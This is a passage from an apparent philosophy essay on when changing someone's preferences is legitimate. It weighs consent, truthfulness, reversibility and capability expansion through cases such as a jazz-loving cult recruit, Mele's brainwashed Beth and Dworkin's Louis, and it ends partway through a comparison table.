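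People who have already changed can describe the change to someone considering it, but their testimony has the same weakness as later approval, because they judge the change by the preferences it gave them. In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends and relatives have all done so already. They say it is the best thing ever, and they may be right, but they are judging it as vampires.

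The ambitious woman can agree to the process. She can find out how the therapist works, who is paying, how many clients leave early and how hard it is to stop. Daniel knew this much about going to concerts and didn't need to know more. Such agreement shows that nobody forced a person into the process, but not that the value they end up with is worth having. It is also easy to get someone to agree to the first step alone, as when Elsa agreed to attend a few meetings.

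Therapists therefore need continuing consent as well. A client who can say no each week knows more each time about what she is accepting. But by the twentieth session, the therapist has partly shaped the person who is agreeing. Her most recent opinion shouldn't automatically prevail, because, as Chwang (2009) points out in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, a person may have said no yesterday while sober and yes today while drunk. Joel Feinberg would follow the decision the person made most voluntarily, but Chwang doubts that this always works. Suppose a creature loves his red hat but, in the only five lucid minutes of his life, forbids anyone ever to let him wear it again. It isn't obvious that a decision made in those five minutes should govern the rest of his life.

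In therapy, there is a good case for giving a client's objections more weight than her enthusiasm. If she wants to stop halfway, the therapist should stop, even if she once promised to finish. Her growing enthusiasm is a weaker reason to go further or faster, because the therapy itself may be producing it.

When nobody can ask for a person's consent, philosophers sometimes turn to hypothetical consent, which is what the person would agree to if she were calm and well informed. Husak's *Paternalism and Consent* begins with Billy, a four-year-old who skips his vegetables and eats only the ice cream. If Billy understood nutrition, he would presumably accept some carrots, because he would want to be healthy. It is much less clear whether someone indifferent to jazz would agree to be made to love it if she were fully informed. Full information would include what it is like to love jazz, which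 she can't know while she is indifferent to it. If we instead imagine her already loving jazz, she is consenting after the change.

### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein needed a consent test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists its healthier dishes first. Their criterion is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew takes this to mean that, after the nudge, a person with full information and no lapses in reasoning would be glad of it.

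Judging a nudge by whether the person later approves of it works well for lunch, but less well when the nudge changes the person's values. Pettigrew uses the case of the reluctant man to explain an objection by Paul and Sunstein. If a government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad afterwards, so the nudge would pass. Yet it seems illegitimate, because the officials overrode his original aims and gave him the new ones that lead him to approve.

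Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that for life-changing choices the criterion may not give a single answer, since people might be happy either way. The reluctant man would endorse his choice whether or not he adopted. Paul and Sunstein think that asking which life contains more welfare might settle such cases, although there are serious questions about whether two such lives can be compared. Meanwhile, a counsellor whose client is torn about having children has good reason to follow Miller and Rollnick's advice and stay neutral.

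Requiring approval both before and after the nudge would protect the reluctant man but not the eager man, who would approve at both times and still be worse off as a parent. Pettigrew therefore asks instead whether, at both times, the nudge serves the weighted average of the person's values, which rules out nudging the eager man.

The same rule permits the government to nudge the reluctant man, which is hard to accept. He may decide for himself to give his future values a quarter of the weight, but an official who assumes that weight for him has taken over the most personal part of the decision. Pettigrew admits that officials may not know what weights people give their future values, and that some people have never settled on any.

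Sunstein (2024) makes a more modest claim for the criterion, arguing that welfare is what ultimately matters and that people's own judgements are "a good (if imperfect) way" to test whether a nudge has increased it. On this view, later approval is evidence that a change was good, and its strength depends on how the person came to approve.

### Consent after the fact

Others have given later approval a larger role. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, tried to justify paternalism, meaning coercion for a person's own good, by that person's actual consent. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes Carter's condition, which is met if the person consents before or after the coercion, or is disposed to consent once someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had earlier described a parent's restrictions as a "wager"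 that the child will come to see the wisdom of the restrictions.

A person can be glad that something happened without having consented to it. Chwang retells Van De Veer's example of a man who misses a plane because a gang knocks him unconscious. The plane later explodes. The man is delighted to have missed it, but he can still demand compensation from the gang. Chwang therefore defines subsequent consent as not minding what the other person did, and so giving up any claim against them. Elsa could be glad that she loves jazz and still sue the cult. Colorado's new law helps people who do mind having been put through conversion therapy by giving them more time to bring claims.

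Later objection doesn't always make an act wrong, either. Suppose someone pulls a man back from a bridge that the man doesn't know is unsafe. If the man resents it, the rescuer must not interfere again, but The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that the first rescue was still justified, as long as the rescuer didn't know the man would object.

Subsequent consent is most likely to justify intervening in emergencies like this, because the rescuer doesn't change the man's values. Later approval is less reliable when the intervention does change someone's values, as a study of conversion therapy suggests. In 2003 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer published interviews with 200 people who said they had become more heterosexual, many of whom he had found through organisations that promoted such change. In 2012 he apologised, saying he'd had no way of knowing whether their accounts were true.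 These people approved of what they had been through, but some may have needed to believe it had worked.

### Approval that the process itself produces

Victims of fully successful brainwashing are grateful for it, so if later approval were enough to justify changing someone's preferences, the most thorough manipulation would be the easiest to justify.

Asking whether the person approves of her approval doesn't help. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes Ann, a teenager with a terrible voice who wants to be a pop star and wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. Someone who hoped to change the ambition without going against her wishes could first change her wish for no interference. The same method works however many layers of approval she has.

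Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her passionately want whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will be thrilled that it is. All her preferences would be satisfied, and she would have no complaint, but most people would still refuse to be plugged in. Zinke concludes that explaining this refusal requires appealing to something besides satisfied preferences, such as whether a person is the author of what she wants.

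Approval can still be informative when the process leaves people free to withhold it. Suppose a programme is equally likely to be good or bad for those who take it, and that 80 per cent of them will approve if it is good and 20 per cent if it is bad. One participant's approval then raises the chance that it is good from 50 per cent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80 per cent. But if the organisers can get 95 per cent to approve in either case, the chance stays at 50 per cent. For this reason, Elsa's praise for her cult, even if sincere, is no evidence that it is good for her.

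The simplest fix is to count approval only if the process didn't cause it. This rule excludes brainwashing, but also almost everything else. Daniel approves of his weeks of listening because they taught him to hear what was in the music. A woman whose depression has lifted is glad of the treatment partly because it restored her ability to be glad. Someone can hardly appreciate a really new value without having gone through the process, so the rule would discount her approval in exactly the cases where the test is needed.

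Ordinary education would do worst of all. Chwang credits Haley Richmond with pointing out that in almost any successful upbringing, parents instil the values by which their children later approve of it. A brainwashed adult's earlier opinion can take priority over the new one, but a child had no earlier opinion, and we can't ask a version of her who grew up without influences because none exists.

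Chwang answers that some causes of approval undermine it and others don't. Brainwashing produces approval by bypassing a person's reason, whereas the man on the bridge still makes up his own mind about his rescuer. Chwang doesn't say exactly which causes are acceptable. The philosophers Alfred Mele and John Christman have tried to do so by setting conditions on how a person came to have a desire.

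Even this looser rule is hard for parents to meet, because much early training also bypasses reason. A toddler who learns to like spinach by tasting it ten times, or to say "thank you" when her mother raises an eyebrow, hasn't weighed any reasons. If she says at 30 that she is glad of the training, her approval is partly a product of it. Her approval counts for more if she later became able to reconsider the training and could have decided that her parents were wrong. If a woman brought up in a strict faith has friends who left it and chooses to stay, her choice is better evidence in favor of her upbringing than the same choice by a woman whose family never let her meet a doubter.

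The value of a former pupil's approval therefore depends partly on what the school taught her later. Teachers can increase that value by showing pupils the best arguments against what they were taught when they were small. The Chinese politics course gave students little chance to dispute its contents, so their later trust in officials is weak evidence in the course's favour. Later approval of reading lessons is much better evidence, since a woman who can read can look up the case against her own schooling.

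## Truthfulness and the appeal to reasons

A person's consent and later approval both count for less if someone lied to her or got round her judgement. Many writers therefore think that anyone who sets out to change another person's preferences must be truthful about it. The requirement comes in three strengths:

- Honesty: the influencer tells no falsehoods.
- Disclosure: the influence would survive the person's finding out how it works.
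- Reasons: the influence works through the person's capacity to weigh reasons.

Honesty excludes very little if it only rules out lying. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) gives the example of an airline ticket advertised at "just $199", with no mention of fees that bring the price to $299. The seller deceives people without making a false statement, so honesty also has to rule out misleading people on purpose.

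Even truthfulness isn't enough. In 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. People who saw fewer cheerful posts then wrote fewer themselves. The effects were very small, and Facebook told nobody anything false, but the experiment caused widespread alarm. A company that can do this could also make its users sadder or angrier without their knowing.

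### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explains what is wrong with some hidden influences:

1. A person is autonomous if she decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision.
2. She decides for herself only if her own view of what is valuable helps to explain her commitments.
3. An influence is covert if it can explain a commitment only while she is unaware of it.
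4. When a covert influence explains a commitment, her own account of why she has it is irrelevant.
5. So covert influence undermines her autonomy.

Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and at the interval the audience wants ice cream. They think they want it because it is delicious, but an observer would explain the desire only by the frames. Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), thinks people greatly overestimate such techniques. In Crisp's other, more ordinary example, an advertisement links a brand of cosmetics to women's unconscious desire for adventure. If it openly told adventurous women to buy this brand, they would laugh at it.

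Colburn objects only to influences that have to stay hidden to work, since most people don't know where most of their tastes came from. A man who learns that he likes carrots because his mother served them a dozen times can go on liking carrots. The case of pictures is less clear. Viewers can still like a picture after learning that repetition has reassured them, but if they have mistaken ease of viewing for merit, finding out might spoil the effect.

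The same distinction separates the fox who decides that the grapes are sour from people who openly plan their own characters. A woman who is always hungry might cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can afford to eat more. Her plan works even though she knows why she is doing it, whereas the fox can't go on thinking the grapes sour once he realises that his only reason is that he can't reach them. Someone might even hire an expert to change her own character by covert methods, because her decision to do so would be open. The distinction therefore allows some of the self-deception people use to acquire tastes.

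In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. This is plausible about the preferences themselves. The ice cream tastes just as good, and a filmgoer who learns about the trick may find reasons of her own to want some. But she can still complain that the cinema influenced her without her knowledge.

Disclosure also fails to exclude some bad influences. Sunstein points out that coercion usually depends on transparency, since a threat works only if the victim knows about it. The drugs would presumably have worked on Elsa even if the cult had told her what was in them. To exclude such cases, "survive" has to mean that the person would still accept the influence once she knew how it worked, not just that it would still affect her.

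### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known example shows why this matters. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that many other things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace her competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new values when she reflects on them.

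Ann developed her values herself, but the dean chose Beth's. Anyone who looked only at the two women's present states of mind would miss this difference and have to call both autonomous or neither. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), many philosophers take cases like Beth's to show that people's responsibility for what they do depends partly on their history.

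John Christman proposed a historical condition for autonomy in 1991. On his account, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. She must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of anything that inhibits her ability to reflect. Beth's new values fail this condition because the old Beth would certainly have resisted.

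In later work, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she learned how she came to have it. Beth might not, since successful brainwashing leaves its victims grateful. Christman can answer that her reflection doesn't count, because the brainwashers removed the values she would have used to object. But for an adult, it is simpler to ask what she would have said about the process beforehand. That question doesn't help with a two-year-old, who would resist most training, even training to eat spinach, if she understood what her parents were doing.

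Mele's own diagnosis is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess her values. But bypassing can also be trivial. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes another of his characters, Carl, who has given up snacks for six months but has a few moderate cravings a day. If someone secretly implanted one more craving of the same strength, Carl could resist that one too, and he would probably be responsible if he gave in. This wouldn't excuse whoever implanted the craving, but it shows that what was done to Beth was far worse, because she had no means of resisting.

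### Teaching a child not to hit

Parents who think a school has changed their children's values illegitimately often accuse it of indoctrination. Philosophers have defined indoctrination by its method, content, intention or result. A simple case helps to compare these definitions. A two-year-old hits another child to get a toy truck. Her father takes her away and firmly tells her not to hit, and does so every time until she stops wanting to. He has changed what she wants without giving her an argument, but hardly anyone would call this indoctrination.

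*Indoctrination* (Ranalli 2022) describes the method account, on which teachers indoctrinate when they get pupils to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it rationally. The father has done this. A defender could limit the account to pupils who are already able to evaluate the belief, and Ranalli's explanation of why bypassing reason seems disrespectful supports this limit. But the account then has trouble with skilful indoctrinators, whose pupils may debate very well because they have been taught arguments for the doctrine and rebuttals of the usual objections.

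The content account defines indoctrination as teaching an ideology. A rule against hitting isn't an ideology, so on this account the father isn't indoctrinating, but he also wouldn't be if he had said that a monster eats children who hit. Yet a lesson on why democracy is a just system would count as indoctrination. Restricting the account to false or unjustified ideologies doesn't help much, because reasonable people disagree about which those are.

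Ivan Snook defined indoctrination as teaching someone with the intention that she believe something regardless of the evidence. Merry (2005), in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, similarly holds that a parent who tells a small child that the dead face judgement, or are reborn, is indoctrinating her only if he hopes to make the belief unshakable. The father who forbids his two-year-old to hit wants a firm rule for now, because a child that young would always think she had a good reason to make an exception. He presumably also wants her to be able to think about self-defence when she is older. Merry considers killing horrible, but hopes that his own children will be able to consider whether euthanasia is an exception. This account is weak because it excludes a zealot who sincerely believes that all the evidence supports him, even though he may teach his pupils to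 ignore evidence without intending to.

On the result account, indoctrination is teaching that produces dogmatism, the habit of dismissing relevant challenges to one's beliefs. The girl may grow up unwilling to hear any argument for punching her colleagues. Ranalli allows that some dogmatism is harmless, such as refusing to take flat-earth theories seriously, and hers seems harmless too. But if indoctrination can be harmless, we can't conclude that someone did wrong just because he indoctrinated a child.

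The intention and result accounts come closest, because both concern whether the girl will later be able to reconsider the rule. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel rejects the search for a definition of indoctrination. Pavel argues that any definition will also cover non-rational processes that children need to become critical thinkers, such as learning a language, absorbing classroom habits and forming attachments. It makes little sense to ask whether second-graders are suitably open-minded in believing that everyone is welcome in their classroom. Adults are influenced in similar ways. Pavel probably took up philosophy at university more because Socrates was impressive than because of any argument for the examined life.

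This is a good objection to the method account, but it doesn't show that there is no line to draw. Noggle discusses a similar defence of nudges, that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable. Passengers on a packed underground train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, also rejects the argument from unavoidability and defends the usual view that indoctrination is a distinctive vice of teaching. Pavel is right, however, that avoiding indoctrination doesn't settle what to teach, since a school could choose a poor syllabus and still encourage criticism of everything on it.

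### True statements that exploit weakness

The victims of manipulation are often adults, and the manipulator needn't say anything untrue. Suppose a dance studio learns that a widower is lonely. It calls him on the anniversary of his wife's death and tells him, accurately, how friendly its classes are, and he signs up for £2,000 worth of lessons. He may come to love dancing. But if the caller had explained why the studio chose that evening, he would probably have hung up, so the call fails the disclosure test.

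Noggle's own book, also called *Manipulation* (2025), explains such cases by treating manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or it can be akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement. The widower may have made either kind, by overvaluing the classes out of grief or by signing up although he knew he couldn't afford them.

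In the chapter *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that doesn't respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition covers the studio's call whether or not the widower made a mistake, but it is vaguer, since people disagree about what respect requires. Sunstein doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, but he proposes a legal right against some forms of it, including some that use artificial intelligence.

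One of Sunstein's examples involves no concealment. A father who wants his grown-up child to visit him in a remote part of California says that he did the hard work of raising the child and may not live much longer. If the child thinks this over and decides that a visit is only fair, the father has given a reason. But if the child disagrees and goes only because the guilt is unbearable, the father has used pressure, which on Noggle's account works through akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment. A mother who buys her nagging teenager a telephone for the sake of peace, however, may have judged correctly that peace was worth the price. Sunstein's definition suits her case better than Noggle's account does, because the teenager has worn her down without relying on her to make a mistake.

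Appeals to feeling are not wrong in themselves. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets may teach smokers nothing new, but they can make a smoker's fear more proportionate to the danger. When the two-year-old is a little older, her father might ask how she would feel if someone hit her. He would be appealing to her feelings, and also showing her the best reason not to hit.

### How much truthfulness to require, and for whom

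Teachers who exaggerate often mean well. But a teacher who promises a class that they will all love opera by Christmas, when she expects about a fifth of them to, fails even the honesty test. Noggle considers a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later improves the student's career and her ability to reflect on her own life. One could say that the manipulation still counts against what the teacher did, because it temporarily reduced the student's autonomy, but that the later gain outweighs it. Massimo Renzo objects that even a benevolent manipulator doesn't treat the other person as free to choose whether and how to pursue her own ends.

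The opera teacher has little need to exaggerate. If she loves opera, she can say so, and her pupils can make allowances for her enthusiasm. She can also tell them that most beginners are bored and that many who persist come to love it, as long as she mentions those who gave up. A false promise would encourage pupils who are still bored months later to blame themselves, as Callard's music student does.

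Most teachers could meet the honesty and disclosure tests, but few could meet the reasons test if every step had to work by argument. Daniel's love of jazz, for example, came partly from familiarity. A weaker, more reasonable version requires only that the influence leave the person able to weigh the reasons for and against going on with it. Daniel could do this after every concert, but Elsa couldn't once the cult had drugged her, and neither could Beth once the brainwashers had finished.

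For adults, all three requirements should then apply, and disclosure should mean that the person would have accepted the process beforehand if she had known how it worked. Nobody found out how Finley would have reacted to learning that the feed offered jazz clips because they kept people watching. If Finley would not have minded, the feed's influence was much less wrong than if Finley would have closed the app.

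Small children can't meet these conditions, so their parents need a different standard. Honesty still applies, with perhaps a few exceptions such as Father Christmas, which Sunstein considers a harmless lie. Disclosure has to come later, because parents can't explain habit training to a two-year-old, but they should be able to explain it to her at 15, when she can disagree. They should also rely more on reasons as she becomes able to weigh them. The father who taught his daughter not to hit could tell her exactly what he did, but if he had invented the monster, he would have to admit frightening her with a lie.

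## Reversibility, exit and wider capability

A truthful teacher can still leave someone with a want she later regrets. Many people would therefore add that a change in preferences should be reversible, but the word covers three different abilities. A person may be able to stop the change while it is under way (exit), get her old preference back afterwards (undoing), or live well without the thing she now wants, whether or not she still wants it.

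Daniel had the option of exit, because he could leave any concert. He probably can't undo the change, because no effort will make a solo he has learnt to follow sound like noise again. If he moved somewhere without jazz, he would miss it but manage. A heavy coffee drinker, by contrast, can lose his craving by giving up coffee for a few weeks, but he will have a headache today if he goes without a cup.

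### Preferences that flip when the options change

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used reversibility only to detect bad changes in preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he asks why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people fit their wants to what they can get. A utilitarian, who counts only welfare, would see no loss of welfare in keeping the fable's fox away from the grapes once he has decided they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster used "adaptive preference" to mean an unconscious reaction, like the fox's, to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

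Because the fox's distaste depends on his options, it should vanish if he becomes able to reach the grapes. Preferences that people learn from experience tend to last even if the options change back. Suppose a woman in a farming village says she would hate office work. If an office opens nearby and she applies the next morning, her dislike was probably sour grapes. If she works there for a year, comes to like it and still prefers office work after the office has closed, she probably learnt that preference from experience.

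Literacy does very badly on the popular test, which treats being able to reverse a change as a good sign. An adult who can read can't look at a familiar word and see only shapes, and a musician with a trained ear can't stop noticing that the choir is flat. A language may fade after years of neglect, but nobody can give it up at will, and few people would want to. If schools taught only what pupils could later unlearn, they would have very little to teach.

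A lasting preference isn't always a learnt one, however. Mongin (1991), in a critical essay on Elster, points out that habit and learning are both irreversible and look alike from outside. For example, a farmer who has worked in the city goes back nostalgically to the countryside. He may know which life is better because he has tried both, or he may just prefer the one he grew up with out of habit.

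Elster also proposed a tentative rule that autonomous preferences don't reverse when the options change. If a person strictly prefers *x* to *y* when she has one set of options, she shouldn't strictly prefer *y* to *x* when she has another. But he thought the Industrial Revolution had made people's wants more autonomous, and his own example of it includes a reversal. People at first prefer the old way of life to the industrial one. Once industry arrives, they prefer industrial life to the old one, and they would like a fairer industrial society better still, though they can't have it. The reversal breaks the rule, but Elster also took wanting something unavailable as a sign of autonomy, because it shows that people aren't simply adapting to their options. Mongin notes that the two criteria conflict here. The second seems the better guide in this case, since these people have new experience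 as well as new options, and experience is a good reason to change one's mind.

### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster calls deliberately fitting one's wants to one's options "character planning" and thinks it is compatible with autonomy. He observes that the fox downgrades what he can't have, whereas a planner tends to upgrade what she can. Mongin replies that ordinary utility theory can't express this difference, because it has no absolute zero. Suppose grapes are worth 10 to the fox and blackberries 6. He could lower grapes to 2 or raise blackberries to 14. Either way he prefers blackberries by 4, and the two results are the same in the theory.

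Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at how well a person's preferences fit together. He argues that character planning leaves them coherent and sour grapes does not. On Colburn's summary, the fox changes his mind about one bunch of grapes without reconsidering what makes any fruit worth eating, whereas a planner can change her reasons as well. The fox still likes ripe grapes and these look ripe, so his new opinion of them conflicts with his general taste. A planner who can no longer afford to travel might come to value knowing one stretch of coast well. She then has a reason to prefer her Saturday walks there to a tour of six capitals, and she might keep walking even if she could afford to travel again.

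This would help explain why the fox's preference flips so easily, since he never gave up his reasons for wanting grapes. Breakey gives a similar explanation in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. People in the fox's position work up scorn for what they can't have and get into the habit of dwelling on its faults. They still want it underneath, so they drop the scorn easily once they can have it.

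The philosopher David Zimmerman objects that Bovens pays too much attention to the content of preferences and so misses some kinds of sour grapes. In one of Zimmerman's examples, a fox persuades himself that all vermilion grapes are sour. His preferences are now coherent enough, but he is still deceiving himself. Elsa raises the same difficulty. A thorough cult would change a recruit's reasons along with her tastes, and might leave her more coherent than Daniel, who still isn't sure what he hears in jazz. We therefore have little reason to trust preferences just because they are coherent, even though incoherence is a reason to suspect them.

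### Leaving a monastery, an apprenticeship and a gambling app

If many of the best changes are permanent, being able to exit matters more than being able to undo them. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is free of them now and loves the game. She needed a way to stop when she was ten, because taking that love away now would cost her something she values and would not make up for what her parents did.

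Monasteries have long made some provision for exit. Under the sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, a newcomer has to wait several days before the monks let him in. Over the following year they read him the whole Rule three times and tell him he is free to leave if he can't keep it. Once he takes his vows, he is no longer allowed to leave, but the monks keep his old clothes in case he does.

A novice who takes vows deliberately gives up the option to leave, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast so he couldn't follow the sirens. Elster calls this precommitment. Mongin describes a soldier who asks to go to the front and may hope that the fighting will make him braver. A novice may similarly hope that monastic life will stop him wanting any other. The vow is much easier to accept if he has first had a year of well-informed chances to leave. But a vow taken at 20 still binds him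 at 50, and his contentment by then is weaker evidence than it seems that he chose well. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they were unsure beforehand.

Benjamin Franklin had a worse contract than a novice. At 12 he signed an agreement to work for his brother, a Boston printer, until he was 21. They quarrelled, his brother beat him, and at 17 Franklin quit. His brother made sure that no other printer in Boston would hire him, so he ran away to Philadelphia and found work at a press there. He had no right to leave, but he took his skill with him, which was worth as much to another printer as to his brother. A modern apprentice can resign at any time, but she may find it hard to do so in her third year of low pay, with a certificate a year away. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people persist with failing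 projects because of what they have already put into them. An employer who gave a certificate for each stage of training would make it easier to leave.

A gambler has to quit again every evening, even though a gambling app, which anyone can delete in seconds, seems to offer the easiest exit of the three. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term urges from longer-term commitments, and a gambler who is committed to quitting may still reinstall the app. Companies can also make leaving harder. Until Britain's Gambling Commission banned the practice in 2021, online casinos could let customers cancel a withdrawal and gamble the money. British gamblers can now join a scheme that shuts them out of licensed sites for at least six months, and they can't end the exclusion early. Like the monk, they give up a freedom in order to become different, though what they give up is the freedom to return to those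 sites.

Permission to leave is therefore a poor measure of whether someone is able to leave. A person may lack the self-control to leave even when allowed to, or may, like Franklin, have somewhere to go despite being forbidden to leave.

The ability to live well without a thing matters too, but it would be a mistake to demand this of every new preference. The Stoics and Epicureans thought it unwise to want what one might not get. Breakey agrees that such desires bring disappointment and anxiety, and defends giving them up, even half-consciously, as when a person tells herself to get over an old lover. But a father who could lose his children and be perfectly happy wouldn't value them much. Dependence is more worrying when whoever created the want also controls the supply. A child who learns to love reading can borrow books from any library, but if Elsa's cult had taught her to love hymns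 that only its members could sing, she would have had to give them up to leave.

### Capability as a test

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how well a person's life is going by her capabilities, meaning what she is really able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied she feels. A fasting man and a starving man may eat equally little, but only the fasting man could eat more if he chose.

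They distrust satisfaction partly because people get used to deprivation. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. The widows probably weren't that much healthier, and Sen argues that they had come to expect less. Breakey would ask whether such women had changed their preferences. Some people stop wanting a thing, but others still want it and learn that nobody, including themselves, has to act on their wishes. Breakey calls the second response resignation, and a resigned woman needs to believe that her existing wishes count, not to form new ones.

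Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach suggests that a change counts as cultivation if it enlarges what the person can do and appreciate, though they didn't set out to classify ways of changing preferences. Literacy passes this test easily, which helps explain why hardly anyone minds that it is permanent. Most gambling apps fail because they take up time and money and teach very little. But capability, unlike exit, concerns the result of a change. The man whose captor kept him in an opera house gained a capability, so passing this test isn't enough to make a change legitimate.

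The test is also hard to apply when people gain one ability and lose another. Suppose a shop sells 100 wines. Before taking a wine course, a man enjoys 80 of them, including all 50 that he can afford. Afterwards he can tell most of them apart, but he enjoys only 40 and can afford only 10 of those. If he were rich, he could buy all 40, and the change would look much better. The same course could therefore widen a rich student's capability while narrowing a poorer student's. A good teacher could limit the loss by showing students what to notice in inexpensive wines.

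### Louis and his expensive tastes

Someone who acquires an expensive taste may also want other people to help pay for it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considers this in *What is Equality?* (1981), where he discusses whether justice requires equal welfare or equal resources. He imagines Louis, who lives in a society where everyone has the same wealth and welfare. Louis deliberately cultivates a taste for something costly, such as opera or fine claret. His income now brings him less welfare than his neighbours get from theirs, so a society committed to equal welfare would apparently have to give him some of their money.

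In Dworkin's example, Louis deliberately cultivates an expensive taste, and equal welfare would require giving him more resources than other people. Dworkin thinks this would be unfair. Louis is free to spend his equal share on a life that he considers better but enjoys less, as long as he doesn't ask other people to make up the difference. Dworkin takes this as a reason to prefer equal resources to equal welfare.

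The political philosopher G. A. Cohen first argued that whether people should be compensated for expensive tastes depends on whether they are responsible for them. In his example, Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul can't help hating fishing, so Cohen would subsidise his photography. He wouldn't have subsidised Louis, who chose to develop a taste for opera. According to Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), Cohen later gave up the view that no chosen disadvantage deserves compensation, and made an exception for expensive tastes that rest on a judgement of value. On this later view, if Louis took up opera because he judged it worth loving, its high price is bad luck for which he can be compensated.

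Dworkin's defenders answer that Louis doesn't consider himself worse off than his neighbours, all things considered. He wouldn't swap his love of opera for their cheaper pleasures, so it is hard to see what he can complain about. Cohen reasonably replies that Louis can be glad of the taste and still complain about how much it costs. But that doesn't show that his neighbours should pay, especially if they have given up expensive interests of their own.

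Both sides can agree that Louis did nothing wrong in cultivating the taste. The case is harder when a teacher chooses a taste for somebody else. If a school teaches poor children to love opera in a town where the cheapest seat costs a day's wages, it gives them something valuable but also a new reason to feel poor. This is a reason to sell cheaper seats rather than to keep the children away from opera.

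### Who decides which capabilities count

Almost any change enlarges some ability. A cult could say its members have learnt to feel the leader's presence, and a casino could say its customers have become quicker at poker. So somebody has to decide which abilities matter. Nussbaum proposes a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and play. Sen prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. A fixed list may impose one philosopher's view of a good life on people who don't share it, but public discussion may go badly if the people with most to gain have learnt to expect little.

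A mathematical measure of empowerment counts options without ranking them. It avoids the dispute over which options are more valuable, but only by counting a hundred flavours of crisps the same as a hundred books.

Breakey suggests looking for the limits of adaptation. Most children get over the wish to fly, and Nussbaum agrees that they are better off for it. But people who have no control over their lives often don't adapt like this and become resigned instead. Some control over one's life may therefore be a real need, whatever a person's culture or upbringing. The suggestion works fairly well for basic needs, but it can't be used to decide whether a school should teach chess or the violin.

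The person's own judgement is usually, but not always, the best guide to such choices. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't mind. If she stopped minding, she would approve of the change. The capability test gives a reason to doubt her judgement, because her reluctance may be the first sign that she is forming plans of her own.

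People can agree more easily about abilities that are useful in almost any life. A nun, a trader and a farmer can all use reading, arithmetic and the habit of asking whether a claim is true. A teacher can defend teaching these without settling how people ought to live. Adults should normally decide for themselves which narrower tastes to cultivate, and parents may decide for a small child as long as they leave her future open.

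### The harm of blocking a change

Too much caution about changing people can also harm them. Ammann argues that a society that kept people from pursuing values they only half understood would take away part of their freedom to shape their own lives. Mill's defence of free speech supports the same conclusion, because people have often been wrong about what is valuable and need room to change their minds.

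People's attention can narrow without anyone forbidding anything. Ammann borrows from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen the idea that explicit measures of success have this effect. Staff at a college that ranks students by grades may gradually stop noticing which students are curious or wise. In another of Ammann's examples, a woman who is convinced that only Greek mythology is worth reading never finds out whether she would enjoy magical realism. Ammann is defending changes that people determine for themselves, so a woman who is content with Greek myths can go on reading them. This is a reply to the possible objection that people want to keep their deepest values, not to have them improved.

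A rule that allowed only reversible changes would block many good ones, since it would rule out most of education. The other tests can also block good changes if people apply them rigidly, as the table shows for six cases.

| Case | Consent | Truthfulness | Reversibility | Capability expansion | Where the tests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel spends weeks listening to jazz | Yes, throughout | Yes | Could stop; probably can't undo it | Yes | He passes everything except undoing |
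| Elsa's cult drugs her until she loves jazz | Only to the first meetings | No; the drugs bypass her judgement | Couldn't stop; may not be able to undo it | Gains jazz, loses control over her values | Her new taste counts in favour, almost everything else against |
| Finley's feed keeps showing clips about jazz | Nobody asked | No known lies, but no disclosure | Could close the app, if not hooked | Yes | A wider taste, but no consent |
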